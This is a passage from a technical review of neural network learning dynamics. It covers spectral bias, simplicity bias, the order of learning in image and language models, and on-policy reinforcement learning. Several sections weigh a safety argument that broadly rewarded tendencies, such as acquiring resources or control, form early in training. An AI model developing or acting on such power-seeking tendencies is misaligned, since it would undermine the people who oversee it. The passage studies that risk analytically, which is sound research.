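The fast wave takes 100 times as long. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that eigenvalues can also fall exponentially with frequency and that the bias should be stronger with smooth activation functions. If each step up in frequency divided the eigenvalue by e, the fast wave would take about 8,100 times as long. The errors on both waves start shrinking immediately, with no plateau. Stopping training early leaves out the patterns with small eigenvalues, and *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) uses this in a theory of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

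Researchers saw the effect before they could explain it. *Spectral methods* (2026) recounts that in 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tracked the output of ReLU networks during training and found that the networks fit the target's low frequencies before its high ones. The same year, *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proved that the kernel's eigenvalues control the error at each frequency, and that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, networks learn lower-degree polynomials faster. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), later work extended the early proofs to unevenly distributed inputs.

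Networks do not inherently prefer low frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) derives a more general preference for the main patterns of variation in the inputs, in very deep networks whose kernel stays almost fixed. Shifting the random features that encode the inputs can make a network learn frequencies near a chosen value before lower ones.

This is consistent with the earlier result that lazy linear networks learn all modes at nearly the same time, because that result assumed inputs of equal variance, which make the eigenvalues equal. In general, the eigenvalues depend on the inputs and the architecture, but not on the correct outputs. In a very wide lazy network with a separate output for each task, a pattern therefore has the same eigenvalue whether one task needs it or a hundred do, so spectral bias does not favor patterns that are useful on many tasks.

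### Fewest units, lowest frequency, most widely shared

People often cite all these results as evidence that networks learn simple things first, and then take "simple" to mean "general". In the four-item example, the meanings coincide. The best linear network with a single hidden unit represents the mode "all living things", which covers every item. Its item pattern is the same for every item, so it also has the lowest possible frequency.

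When a few items share many features, ranking patterns by breadth can differ from ranking them by how many hidden units the best network needs before it includes them. If sixteen items have one feature in common and two other items have ten, the narrow pattern is stronger, so the best linear network with one hidden unit represents that pattern instead of the broad one. The patterns can't be ordered by frequency here, because each item has its own input slot and all items are therefore equally far apart.

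Frequency can also conflict with both of the others. Let all inputs be 1 or −1 at random, and let a network have ten outputs, one for each task. The correct output for task j is x₁x₂x₃ + z_j, where z_j is an input that matters only to that task. The product x₁x₂x₃ is the most widely shared pattern, since all ten tasks need it. It is also cheap in units. With S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, three ReLU units compute it exactly:

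ReLU(S + 3) − 2 ReLU(S + 1) + 2 ReLU(S − 1) − 1.

These three units remove a squared error of 10, 1 for each task, while three units used for the z inputs would remove only 3. But for inputs of this kind, the equivalent of frequency is degree, the number of inputs multiplied together. The product ranks last by that measure because it has degree 3, while each z_j has degree 1.

A smooth network with small starting weights begins by learning from the z inputs, because the product is uncorrelated with each individual input and so adds nothing to the input-output correlation matrix. For a single task, this follows from Rawal and DeWeese, since Γ comes entirely from z_j. There is no theorem yet for ten outputs, but the same approximation near zero implies that the network starts learning the ten narrow patterns before the one that all the tasks share.

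More generally, a network may need few units to compute a pattern but many to find it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, consider products of k inputs hidden among D. Once the right inputs are known, the number of units needed depends on k and not on D. To find those inputs from noisy gradients, a network must start with varied hidden units, and the variety it needs grows roughly as D^(k−1) at a given noise level. For products of three inputs, doubling D roughly quadruples the variety needed. The proof covers learners whose hidden layer does not change when every gradient reading is zero.

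Even when frequencies are the natural units of a task, a network can learn a higher frequency before a lower one. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes a two-layer network that learns addition on a cycle, like adding hours on a clock. When its weights start small, the network learns the frequencies in order of their strength in the encoding of the numbers, strongest first, whether high or low.

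The safety argument therefore requires both that a tendency help on every task and that the network be able to detect, early in training, when it helps. Gathering information may be useful on almost every task, but if when to do it depends on a complicated combination of circumstances, the network could first learn simpler habits that each serve one task.

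## The order of learning observed in image and language models

No theorem yet covers the networks that companies train, but researchers can watch such networks learn by saving copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and testing each one. Most of these studies find that networks learn patterns in a stable order. It is harder to tell whether a network learns a pattern early because many examples share it, because it appears often, or because it is easy to detect.

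### Averages before shapes

A network receives a small color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers. First-order statistics describe each number separately, for example by its average over all pictures of airplanes. Second-order statistics, of which there are about 4.7 million, describe how pairs of numbers vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more numbers at once, and recognizable shapes mostly depend on them.

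In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained networks on synthetic data sets that approximate a real one more and more closely. Early in training, a network trained only on a simplified version did about as well on real images as a network trained on the real ones.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. If a network uses only first- and second-order statistics, removing everything else from the images should not reduce its accuracy, and changing those statistics to match another class should change its prediction.

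To remove the higher-order statistics, they computed the averages and covariances of each class and drew random images from a Gaussian distribution with the same values. For CIFAR-10, the results look nothing like airplanes or birds. To change the low-order statistics of a real image, they used the map

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q,

where m_P and m_Q are the average images of the old and new classes. The matrix A adjusts the covariances while moving the images as little as possible on average. For a single pixel, A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose a pixel averages 100 in airplanes, with a standard deviation of 20, and 140 in birds, with a standard deviation of 40. A value of 110 then becomes 140 + 2 × 10 = 160. The picture still shows an airplane, but its low-order statistics are those of a bird.

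Early in training, networks often classified the edited images by their statistics. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, a ConvNeXt network (a modern image classifier) assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the new class, where guessing would give 10 percent. Accuracy on images with only first-order statistics peaked early, and accuracy on images with second-order statistics peaked later and higher. Both then fell, often to below chance. On some data sets, networks at the earliest stage of training did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones.

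Network size hardly mattered. The pattern appeared with both AdamW and stochastic gradient descent. Adam weakens the mechanism that makes networks learn strong modes first in the linear theory, so the pattern probably does not depend on that mechanism. Belrose and colleagues suggest a different reason. One can write the loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistic, and the term of order n has a factor of 1/n!, so higher orders contribute very little at the start of training. This is their intuition, and they do not prove that training must follow it.

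### From single words to longer patterns

The same idea applies to text, which language models read as tokens (words or pieces of words). Belrose and colleagues proved that the order-n statistics of a token sequence correspond to the frequencies of groups of n tokens. First-order text is a random string of tokens with the same overall frequencies as real text. In second-order text, each token depends only on the one before it.

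They generated both kinds of text from the training data of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and tested models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss on first-order text reached its low point before the loss on second-order text, and both low points came between steps 64 and 256. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions became more specific to real language. The losses later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to identify the kind of text from the earlier part of a sequence. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

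Counting longer groups of tokens soon becomes impractical, because most of them never occur in the data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided this problem by training networks to imitate the text, using a design in which depth limits how many tokens can interact. A network with n layers captures interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one, two and three layers capture interactions among up to two, three and five tokens. Text sampled from such a network keeps the interactions up to that limit and loses the rest.

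Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and tested it on these simplified copies. For about the first 20 epochs, it improved on all of them at a similar rate. Its loss on the low-order copies leveled off after about 60 epochs, while its loss on the high-order copy kept falling.

The order of learning was clearer in an artificial language with known interactions among groups of four tokens. A special three-layer network learned this language in steps. Its loss levelled off at that of the best possible two-token model, and again at that of the best three-token model. The layers changed in order from last to first.

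Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that word frequency, the probabilities of sequences of up to five words, and similarity of meaning account for much of what language models predict during training. The importance of each changed in a similar way across three architectures, although they tested only small models for two of them. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of this similarity.

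However, low-order patterns are not always broad. The pair "Buenos Aires" appears in very few sentences, yet a table of word pairs captures it completely. Such a table cannot capture agreement between a verb and a subject several words earlier, which matters in a large share of sentences. These studies therefore show that networks learn short and simple dependencies first, and these are only sometimes the widely shared ones.

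### Weights that gain rank

Researchers can also look for the order of learning in the weights. When a linear network starts from small weights, each mode it learns adds about one to the rank of the difference between its current and starting weights. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) reports a similar rise in rank as transformers train. The paper proves this for a simplified transformer with diagonal weight matrices and very small starting weights, and its experiments show that it can also happen without those simplifications.

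*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks the singular values of weight matrices in networks trained for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modeling. The largest singular values outgrew the rest, and their directions settled earlier. Yunis also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which leave the images in a class with nothing in common. The inner layers of these networks ended up with a higher rank than those of networks trained on true labels. Yunis suggests that the low rank with true labels may come from structure shared by images in a class.

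But the linear theory predicts the order of learning from the singular values of the data, whereas the singular values of the weights measure how strongly a layer scales each direction. In a linear network, a formula relates the two. No such formula exists for the networks that Yunis studied, and rank can also grow step by step when the next direction learned depends on chance, as it largely does in linear self-attention. Observing the order of learning in a training run therefore can't show that the data's singular values caused it.

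### Common words and early skills

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token usually stayed flat, dropped over a short period and leveled off again. The midpoint of the drop gives a learning time for each token.

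On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context earlier than those that needed more than 256 tokens of context. It learned books, papers and general web text before mathematics, and code last. In ordinary text, however, rare tokens are often also difficult, so these averages cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

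In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with equal numbers of each. It learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, so difficulty alone can produce an order. The order was the same when they made short expressions far more common, so that about 65 percent of the expressions had length 1 and less than 1 percent had length 10. They did not try making long expressions more common, so we do not know how much more common those would have to be to outweigh their difficulty.

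In the linear theory, if a network learns a mode late, it also learns it slowly. In the arithmetic experiment, however, Wang and colleagues found no strong relation between when the model learned an answer and how abruptly it did so. This is only mild evidence against applying the linear formula directly, because they used Adam and a different loss function.

The optimizers Adam and Muon should also narrow the gap between common and rare patterns, because their updates depend less on the size of the gradient. Wang and colleagues trained their language model with Adam, and it still learned common tokens first. They did not repeat the run with another optimizer, so their results don't show how much Adam narrowed the gap.

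Skills emerge in a fairly stable order too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of ten language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when its accuracy first passed 80 percent. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though the models came from four families with different training data. Copying came first, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then changing word forms, such as singular to plural, and then translation.

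Copying helps with almost any text, so its early appearance fits the idea that broadly useful skills come first. But it is also one of the easiest tasks on the list. Agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They think this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task.

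They also built 38 tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the chained task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. Arithmetic explains some of this order. A model that performs each of two steps correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets the chain right only 64 percent of the time, so the chain will reach 80 percent later than the steps do, even if the model learns no new skill in between.

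Language models learn grammar in a similar order. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), models learned within the first 100 training steps whether a verb takes an object. They learned finer classes of verbs after that, and relative clauses only after step 1,000. The order was the same in every run. The mix of training data stayed constant, so changes in the data cannot explain the order. The paper leaves open how much of it comes from frequency and how much from a tendency to learn simple abstractions first.

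### A digit and a photograph

The clearest evidence against a general rule that shared patterns are learned first is an experiment in which two patterns are equally shared. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. A network could identify the class from the digit, the photograph or both.

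Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on 50,000 of these images. To see which half a network used, they replaced one half with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were replaced, but replacing the photographs made no difference. Yet the photographs contained enough information for a network trained on them alone to reach an accuracy of 95.4 percent.

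Later experiments support this result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 48 percent when the digits were random and 99.9 percent when the photographs were random. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each of the ten digits with one of ten kinds of photograph in training, then paired them at random in testing. The network's answer matched the digit in about 99 percent of the test images.

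The digit and the photograph both appeared in every training image, and both always matched the class, so neither breadth nor frequency can explain the preference. The digits were easier to tell apart. Shah and colleagues defined this ease precisely for artificial data, counting a clue as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. A network given one simple clue and 249 complex ones relied only on the simple clue. Networks did this even when the simple clue could give only 95 percent accuracy and each complex one could give 100 percent. They then scored about 95 percent on new data, although the same networks reached 100 percent when the simple clue was absent.

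These results still fit the linear theory in one respect. When a network has one output and the classes are equally common, the input-output correlation matrix depends only on the difference between the class averages. In the simplest of the artificial data sets, one clue is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A second clue is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. If 1 and −1 are equally likely, the second clue averages zero in both classes and has no correlation with the correct answer, so a network with small starting weights starts by learning from the first clue. Similarly, the average picture of a zero is a ring and the average picture of a one is a stroke, while the average pictures of cars and trucks presumably look much more alike. So the networks may well have learned the strongest pattern first, but that pattern was no more widely shared than the one they ignored.

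### Does the network represent the photograph?

A network might represent the photograph internally without using it in its answers. Yunis tested this with a four-layer fully connected network. After ordinary training, swapping the digit for one from the other class caused errors on nearly all the images, while swapping the photograph changed almost nothing. Training with Muon gave the same result.

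Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly from fresh starting weights. After each round, Yunis found the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and blocked them in all later rounds. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. As more directions were blocked, the network used finer details of the digits and eventually the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photograph gave error rates above 70 percent.

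To test whether the networks carried information about the photograph, Yunis trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the activity of the middle layers. It was right 65 percent of the time for five networks from early rounds and 69 percent for five from late rounds, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So networks that mostly ignore the photograph still carry some information about it. This does not show that they learned anything about cars and trucks, because hidden units with random weights would also pass on part of the photograph, and Yunis warns that the classifier was large enough to inflate both scores. The evidence for learning was stronger in the earlier experiment with a digit and a bright pixel, where both clues affected the answers.

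Because the blocking experiment is an intervention, it gives better evidence about causes than watching a training run can. It shows that the strongest directions in the weights carry the clue that the network uses, and that removing them can make it use another. A version that treated each gradient as one long list of numbers, ignoring the structure of the weight matrices, did not have this effect. But the experiment does not show why the digit directions became strongest. The method also did little for larger image classifiers. When Yunis combined the features of ten networks and tested them on a new task, accuracy was 30.4 percent with blocking and 29.8 percent with ordinary random restarts.

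### Breadth with frequency and ease held fixed

More recent experiments control several properties of a clue at once. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes images of digits with an added color and watermark. Researchers can set how reliable each clue is and how many watermark patterns a network must memorize. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gave networks several parity problems at once, each with its own reliability and length. A parity problem asks whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Transformers did better with unreliable clues, while simpler fully connected networks did better on long problems when they had plenty of data. But in both designs every example contains every clue, so breadth does not vary.

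None of the studies above varies breadth while holding frequency and difficulty fixed. An experiment that did so would need two patterns that are equally difficult and equally frequent in training, with one spread over many tasks and the other confined to a single task.

For such a test, the linear theory predicts that a network can learn a feature shared by many items more slowly than a feature of one item, even when both appear equally often. Suppose ten items share a feature and each makes up 1 percent of the training examples, while another feature belongs to a single item that makes up 10 percent. Each feature then appears in 10 percent of the examples. If every item has its own input slot, coded as 1, the shared feature has a singular value of 0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.032, and the single item's feature has a singular value of 0.1. From a starting strength of 0.001, a two-layer network half-learns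 the single item's feature at 34.5τ and the shared feature at about 127τ. The shared feature is slower because the input weights of each of its ten items change on only 1 percent of the examples. If the ten items used the same input weights, the network would learn both features at the same time.

In this case, sharing a pattern across many tasks speeds up learning only when it makes training use the pattern more often in total. So a tendency that helps on a thousand rare tasks won't necessarily form before one that helps on a single very common task.

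## What changes when behavior is learned from reward

In the linear theory, the training data are fixed and every example comes with its correct output. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine what data it gets, and it receives a reward instead of the correct output. It learns nothing about an action it never tries, however high the reward would have been. How soon a widely useful tendency grows therefore depends on how often the policy already shows it, as well as on how many tasks reward it.

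### Two contexts and one shared bias

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a small problem of this kind. A policy faces two contexts and can take two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and the other pairings earn nothing. The policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With two actions, the probability of choosing one is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is that action's score minus the other's.

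Each context has its own weight, θ₁ or θ₂, which raises the score of the correct action there. The contexts also share a bias b, which favors action 1 in both. The probabilities of acting correctly are

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + b)  and  J₂ = σ(θ₂ − b).

The policy learns by REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely whenever it earns a reward. In context 1, each rewarded attempt raises θ₁ by an amount proportional to 1 − J₁. In on-policy learning, where the current policy generates the data, such attempts occur with probability J₁. The average push is therefore J₁(1 − J₁). Call this g₁, and let g₂ be the same quantity for context 2. Then

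dθ₁/dt = g₁,  dθ₂/dt = g₂  and  db/dt = g₁ − g₂.

The score for the correct action in context 1 rises at 2g₁ − g₂, and each small change in that score changes J₁ by g₁ times as much. So

dJ₁/dt = g₁(2g₁ − g₂)  and  dJ₂/dt = g₂(2g₂ − g₁).

Learning stops wherever each probability is 0 or 1. The point (1, 1) is the solution, and (0, 0) is unstable. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are saddles, where the policy always succeeds in one context and always fails in the other. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0, so the policy can pass very close to a saddle but never reach it.

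If g₂ is more than twice g₁, J₁ falls while J₂ rises. At J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.2, for example, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.044 and J₁ falls at a rate of 0.003. Schaul and colleagues call a region where one probability rises and the other falls a winner-take-all region. When J₁ and J₂ are both small, the policy is in such a region if one is more than about twice the other. A policy that starts close to (0, 0), in a random direction from it, has about a 59 percent chance of starting in one.

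By the time the policy has nearly learned the stronger context, it may do worse on the weaker one than it did at the start, and a plateau follows. When J₁ + J₂ = 1, the sum rises at a rate of 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². This rate is 0.125 when both are 0.5 but about 0.0002 when one is 0.01 and the other 0.99, so learning is about 640 times slower in the second case. In simulations with eight contexts, the policy typically learned about three before the first plateau and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

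Schaul and colleagues call the whole effect ray interference, because a plot of the learning paths looks a little like a ray fish. It occurs only when contexts compete for the same weights and poor performance slows learning. Giving each context its own network removed the effect, as did training on randomly chosen actions.

### The extra factor of J

Supervised learning names the correct action every time, so the average push is 1 − J instead of J(1 − J). With the same two contexts and the same shared bias,

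dJ₁/dt = J₁(1 − J₁)[2(1 − J₁) − (1 − J₂)].

At J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.2, both probabilities now rise. The contexts still interfere, with gradients as opposed in direction as before, but the weaker context now has the larger push. J₁ can fall only if it is well ahead of J₂, above (1 + J₂)/2. This system has no saddles or plateaus.

The extra factor of J makes a policy learn some contexts before others, even when it has a single layer of weights and the contexts share none of them. The table shows how long a single context with its own weight takes to reach a 50 percent success rate, calculated from the two gradient factors.

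| Starting success rate | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

A start that is ten times worse adds about 2.5 units of time to the wait under supervised learning, but makes the wait nearly ten times as long under on-policy learning.

Schaul and colleagues point out that J(1 − J) closely resembles a(s − a), which governs each mode of a two-layer linear network. But the factor a comes from the other layer's weights, so large starting weights can remove the delay, whereas J comes from behavior and stays small until the policy succeeds more often. Early growth also roughly follows dJ/dt = J², which turns small head starts into large ones, as in linear self-attention. What the policy already does therefore matters much more than it would in supervised learning.

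That can reverse the advantage of being useful on many tasks. Suppose one habit helps on 1,000 equally frequent tasks and depends on a single shared weight, but the policy initially shows it in only one attempt in 10,000. Another habit helps on just one task, where the policy initially shows it in one attempt in five. Under supervised learning, the broad habit reaches even odds about 200 times sooner than the narrow one. Under on-policy learning, the narrow habit reaches even odds first, after 6.5 units of time, while the broad one takes 10.0.

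### Eight contexts against two

Once a broad tendency starts, learning from reward can make it harder to correct in contexts where it does not belong. In a hypothetical example, a policy starts at even odds between actions A and B in ten contexts. Eight contexts reward A and two reward B. Each context has its own weight, and all ten share a bias toward A.

Let g be the size of each context's gradient at the start. Eight contexts push the shared bias toward A and two push it toward B, so the bias first moves toward A at 6g, while each context's own weight moves at only g. In the eight common contexts, the two effects add up to 7g toward A, the correct action. In the two exceptions, the context's own weight moves toward B at g, which only partly offsets the bias, so the policy first moves toward the wrong action at 5g.

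Supervised and on-policy learning both begin this way, with g = ½ and g = ¼ respectively. They differ in what happens as the exceptions get worse. Let G be the current gradient from each common context and H the gradient from each exception. The score for the correct action in an exception changes at

3H − 8G,

so the exceptions start to recover once 3H is larger than 8G. Under supervised learning, H grows from 0.50 to 0.64 by the time this happens. On-policy, H shrinks from 0.25 to 0.13, because the policy tries B less and less often. It has to wait for the common contexts to be almost fully learned, so that G fades too.

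| | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest success rate in the exceptions | 36% | 16% |
| Time of the lowest point | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Time of return to 50% | 2.3 | 12.1 |

The supervised gradient starts twice as large, which explains a factor of two in the times but not the deeper fall. In both cases the policy ends up correct in all ten contexts. The policy resembles the linear network that temporarily gave the salmon a positive score for flying, except that on-policy learning weakens the correction when the error is largest.

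### Rewards that depend on many steps

In the bandit problems above, a single action determines the reward. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves a model in which the policy makes T decisions before it receives any feedback. The policy is a perceptron, a single layer of weights that gives a yes-or-no answer to each input, and it receives a reward only if all T answers are correct.

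If an episode has T decisions and the chance of getting each one right is P, the speed at which the weights align with the correct rule contains the factor P^(T−1), the chance that all the other decisions are right. With T = 12, this factor is about 0.0005 under random guessing (P = 0.5) and 0.31 at P = 0.9. The expected reward therefore stays on a plateau and then jumps, and longer episodes have longer plateaus. A perceptron trained on correct answers has no such plateau.

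Patel and colleagues also found that shortening the plateau can make the final policy worse. A penalty for failure speeds up early learning, but if it is too large, the policy can settle permanently on a poor solution. Rewarding episodes in which only some of the decisions are correct also speeds up early learning but lowers the final accuracy. They saw the same trade-off in a video game, where agents with four lives learned faster than agents with one life but ended up worse at dodging projectiles. The model has one rule to learn and assumes that actions do not affect later inputs, so it explains why progress on a hard task is delayed but not which of several tendencies a policy ends up with.

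Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a theory of the order in which a model learns tasks of different lengths in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Their simplified transformer can already carry out a single step, but must learn to find the right step in the prompt each time. Only the final answer earns a reward.

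They prove that the transformer learns short problems from reward alone. On problems beyond a certain length, the gradient at the start is exponentially small in the number of steps, although supervised training on every step still works. With a mixture of lengths, the transformer learns the short problems first and then progressively longer ones. If each length is, for example, twice the one before, progress on one makes the next learnable, and the plateaus are comparatively short. If the gaps are much larger, each new length begins with a long plateau at almost no reward. During that plateau, training on the short problems keeps improving the weights, even though the rewards on those problems have stopped rising.

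Sharing helps here because problems of every length need the same skill of finding the right step. The order of learning still depends on how often the model succeeds. The model first learns the skill on problems short enough for it to earn reward, and the skill then carries over to longer ones.

### When actions change the inputs

An agent's actions usually affect what it sees next. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained two identical recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) to push a mass to a target. The networks received the mass's position but not its velocity. One network learned by controlling the mass, and the other learned to copy a trained network's responses to random inputs. The two behaved similarly at the start and end of training but differently in between. Partway through, the copying network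 became much worse at controlling the mass, although its training error was still falling.

The network that controlled the mass learned in three stages. First, it learned to push against the current position, which reduces the error quickly. This makes the mass overshoot, and the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + c) at each step, where c is the strength of the push. With c = 0.04, they become 2.7 times as large over an episode of 50 steps. Learning then plateaued until the network could infer velocity well enough to keep the swings from growing. In the last stage, the network refined its control.

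In a linear version, Ger and Barak traced these stages to the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the network with its environment. No fixed input-output correlation matrix could predict them, because the inputs depend on what the network has learned so far. The network first learned the response that brought reward soonest, and that response created the problem it had to solve in the next stage.

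Something close to the linear theory still holds in simpler settings. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) finds that when an agent learns a separate action for each moment of a chase, the eigenvalues of a single matrix determine when it learns each feature of its path. The agent learns where to end up before it learns the shape of the path, and it learns the coarse shape of its actions before the fine details. According to *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026), an agent learns each parameter independently of the others when rewards are dense, but when rewards are sparse, the learning of one parameter affects the learning of others.

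*From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) derives how the distribution of states an agent visits shifts with each gradient step. It uses very wide networks with fixed features, so its equations cannot show the order in which an agent would learn new features.

### Up and to the left

The most direct evidence that a network trained on reward can learn a broad habit first is a gridworld experiment. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a deep convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest.

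The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese were. It kept this policy for a long time, then switched fairly abruptly to heading for the top-left corner and picking up the cheese if it lay on the way. This second policy reaches the cheese in 57.5 percent of episodes, based on a count of the possible positions. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Some runs with other settings skipped the middle stage.

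Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealized Bayesian learner. It compares policies by their free energy, which is approximately

nG + λ ln n,

where n is the number of episodes seen and G is the regret, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Lower free energy is better, so a simple policy with high regret can win while n is small and lose later. In 25 trained networks, the estimated λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. If the regret of the first two policies differed by 0.1, the ideal learner would switch between them after about 8,900 episodes.

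Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and no one has yet worked out the exact relation between the two. The main theorem also requires that no run can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which rules out many environments where luck affects the reward. The experiment supports the prediction that complexity rises as regret falls, but it cannot show that simplicity causes the order of the stages. Moving up and left could come first because it is simple, because it helps in many episodes, or because a random policy already does it half the time.

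Elliott and colleagues apply their theory directly to the safety argument. A policy of acquiring resources or control may be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to particular environments. If so, the ideal learner could choose the general policy even though it earns less reward. This version of the argument depends on complexity, not on the size of a shared gradient. But by the same formula, the ideal learner stops favoring the general policy once there is enough data, and in the gridworld the network did stop following its general policy when a more specific one earned more.

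### Exploration, baselines and entropy bonuses

Developers can weaken the factor J, most simply by adding exploration, because it depends on how the algorithm collects and weights attempts. If 10 percent of actions are random and the algorithm learns from them without reweighting, then with two actions the gradient factor becomes (0.9J + 0.05)(1 − J), which is no longer zero at J = 0. Schaul and colleagues note that this removes the condition that creates the saddles. However, many algorithms reweight such data to match what the current policy would have done, and exact reweighting restores the factor J.

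Subtracting a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward makes the gradient less noisy but leaves its average unchanged, so by itself it does not alter the order of learning. The quantity an algorithm divides by matters more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods by how much weight they give to problems with different success rates. GRPO, a popular method for language models, makes several attempts at each problem and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. With many attempts, the factor becomes √(J(1 − J)). The paper's method, MaxRL, divides by the average reward instead and approaches supervised learning as the number of attempts grows.

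| Method | J = 0.5 | J = 0.1 | J = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| REINFORCE | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| REINFORCE with 10% random actions | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GRPO, many attempts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

None of these methods can learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 percent, there is a 92 percent chance that all eight fail.

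An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In the two-action problem, a bonus of strength β multiplies the gradient by 1 + β ln((1 − J)/J). With β = 0.1 and J = 0.01, the gradient is 46 percent larger, which helps but does not remove the saddle.

Some of these remedies have had limited success in real language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. An entropy bonus did not make more of the problems solvable, and the model's output became increasingly random. Adding an equal number of easier problems sped up progress at first, but the model then leveled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone.

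Qu and colleagues also trained the model on just one hard problem and one easy one. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly learned the easy problem but learned the hard one much more slowly than it did without the easy one. A closely related easy problem interfered less. They attribute this to ray interference, and the pattern fits that explanation, though a language model's problems share far more than a single bias. Starting some attempts from the opening of a human-written solution did help, because it raised the success rate enough for learning to begin. The improvement carried over to attempts without that opening.

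Two other studies of RLVR have similar results. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training concentrates on problems the model can already solve and can make it worse at others, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that most of the improvement comes from easier examples. All three studies compare easy problems with hard ones, but none varies how many problems a tendency helps with while holding its starting success rate fixed. They therefore support the factor J much more directly than they support any advantage for broad tendencies.

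## Whether behavior rewarded on many tasks forms one dominant mode

A tendency rewarded on many tasks can form a single strong mode, but only if it produces much the same output in every task. If it also lowers reward on some tasks, the mode depends on the task. Researchers have looked for a dominant mode in language models by decomposing the weight changes that reinforcement learning makes. Keeping only one component of the change in each weight matrix reproduces nearly all of the improvement in mathematical reasoning. It is much less clear that these components represent a broadly rewarded tendency.

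### One habit, a hundred tasks

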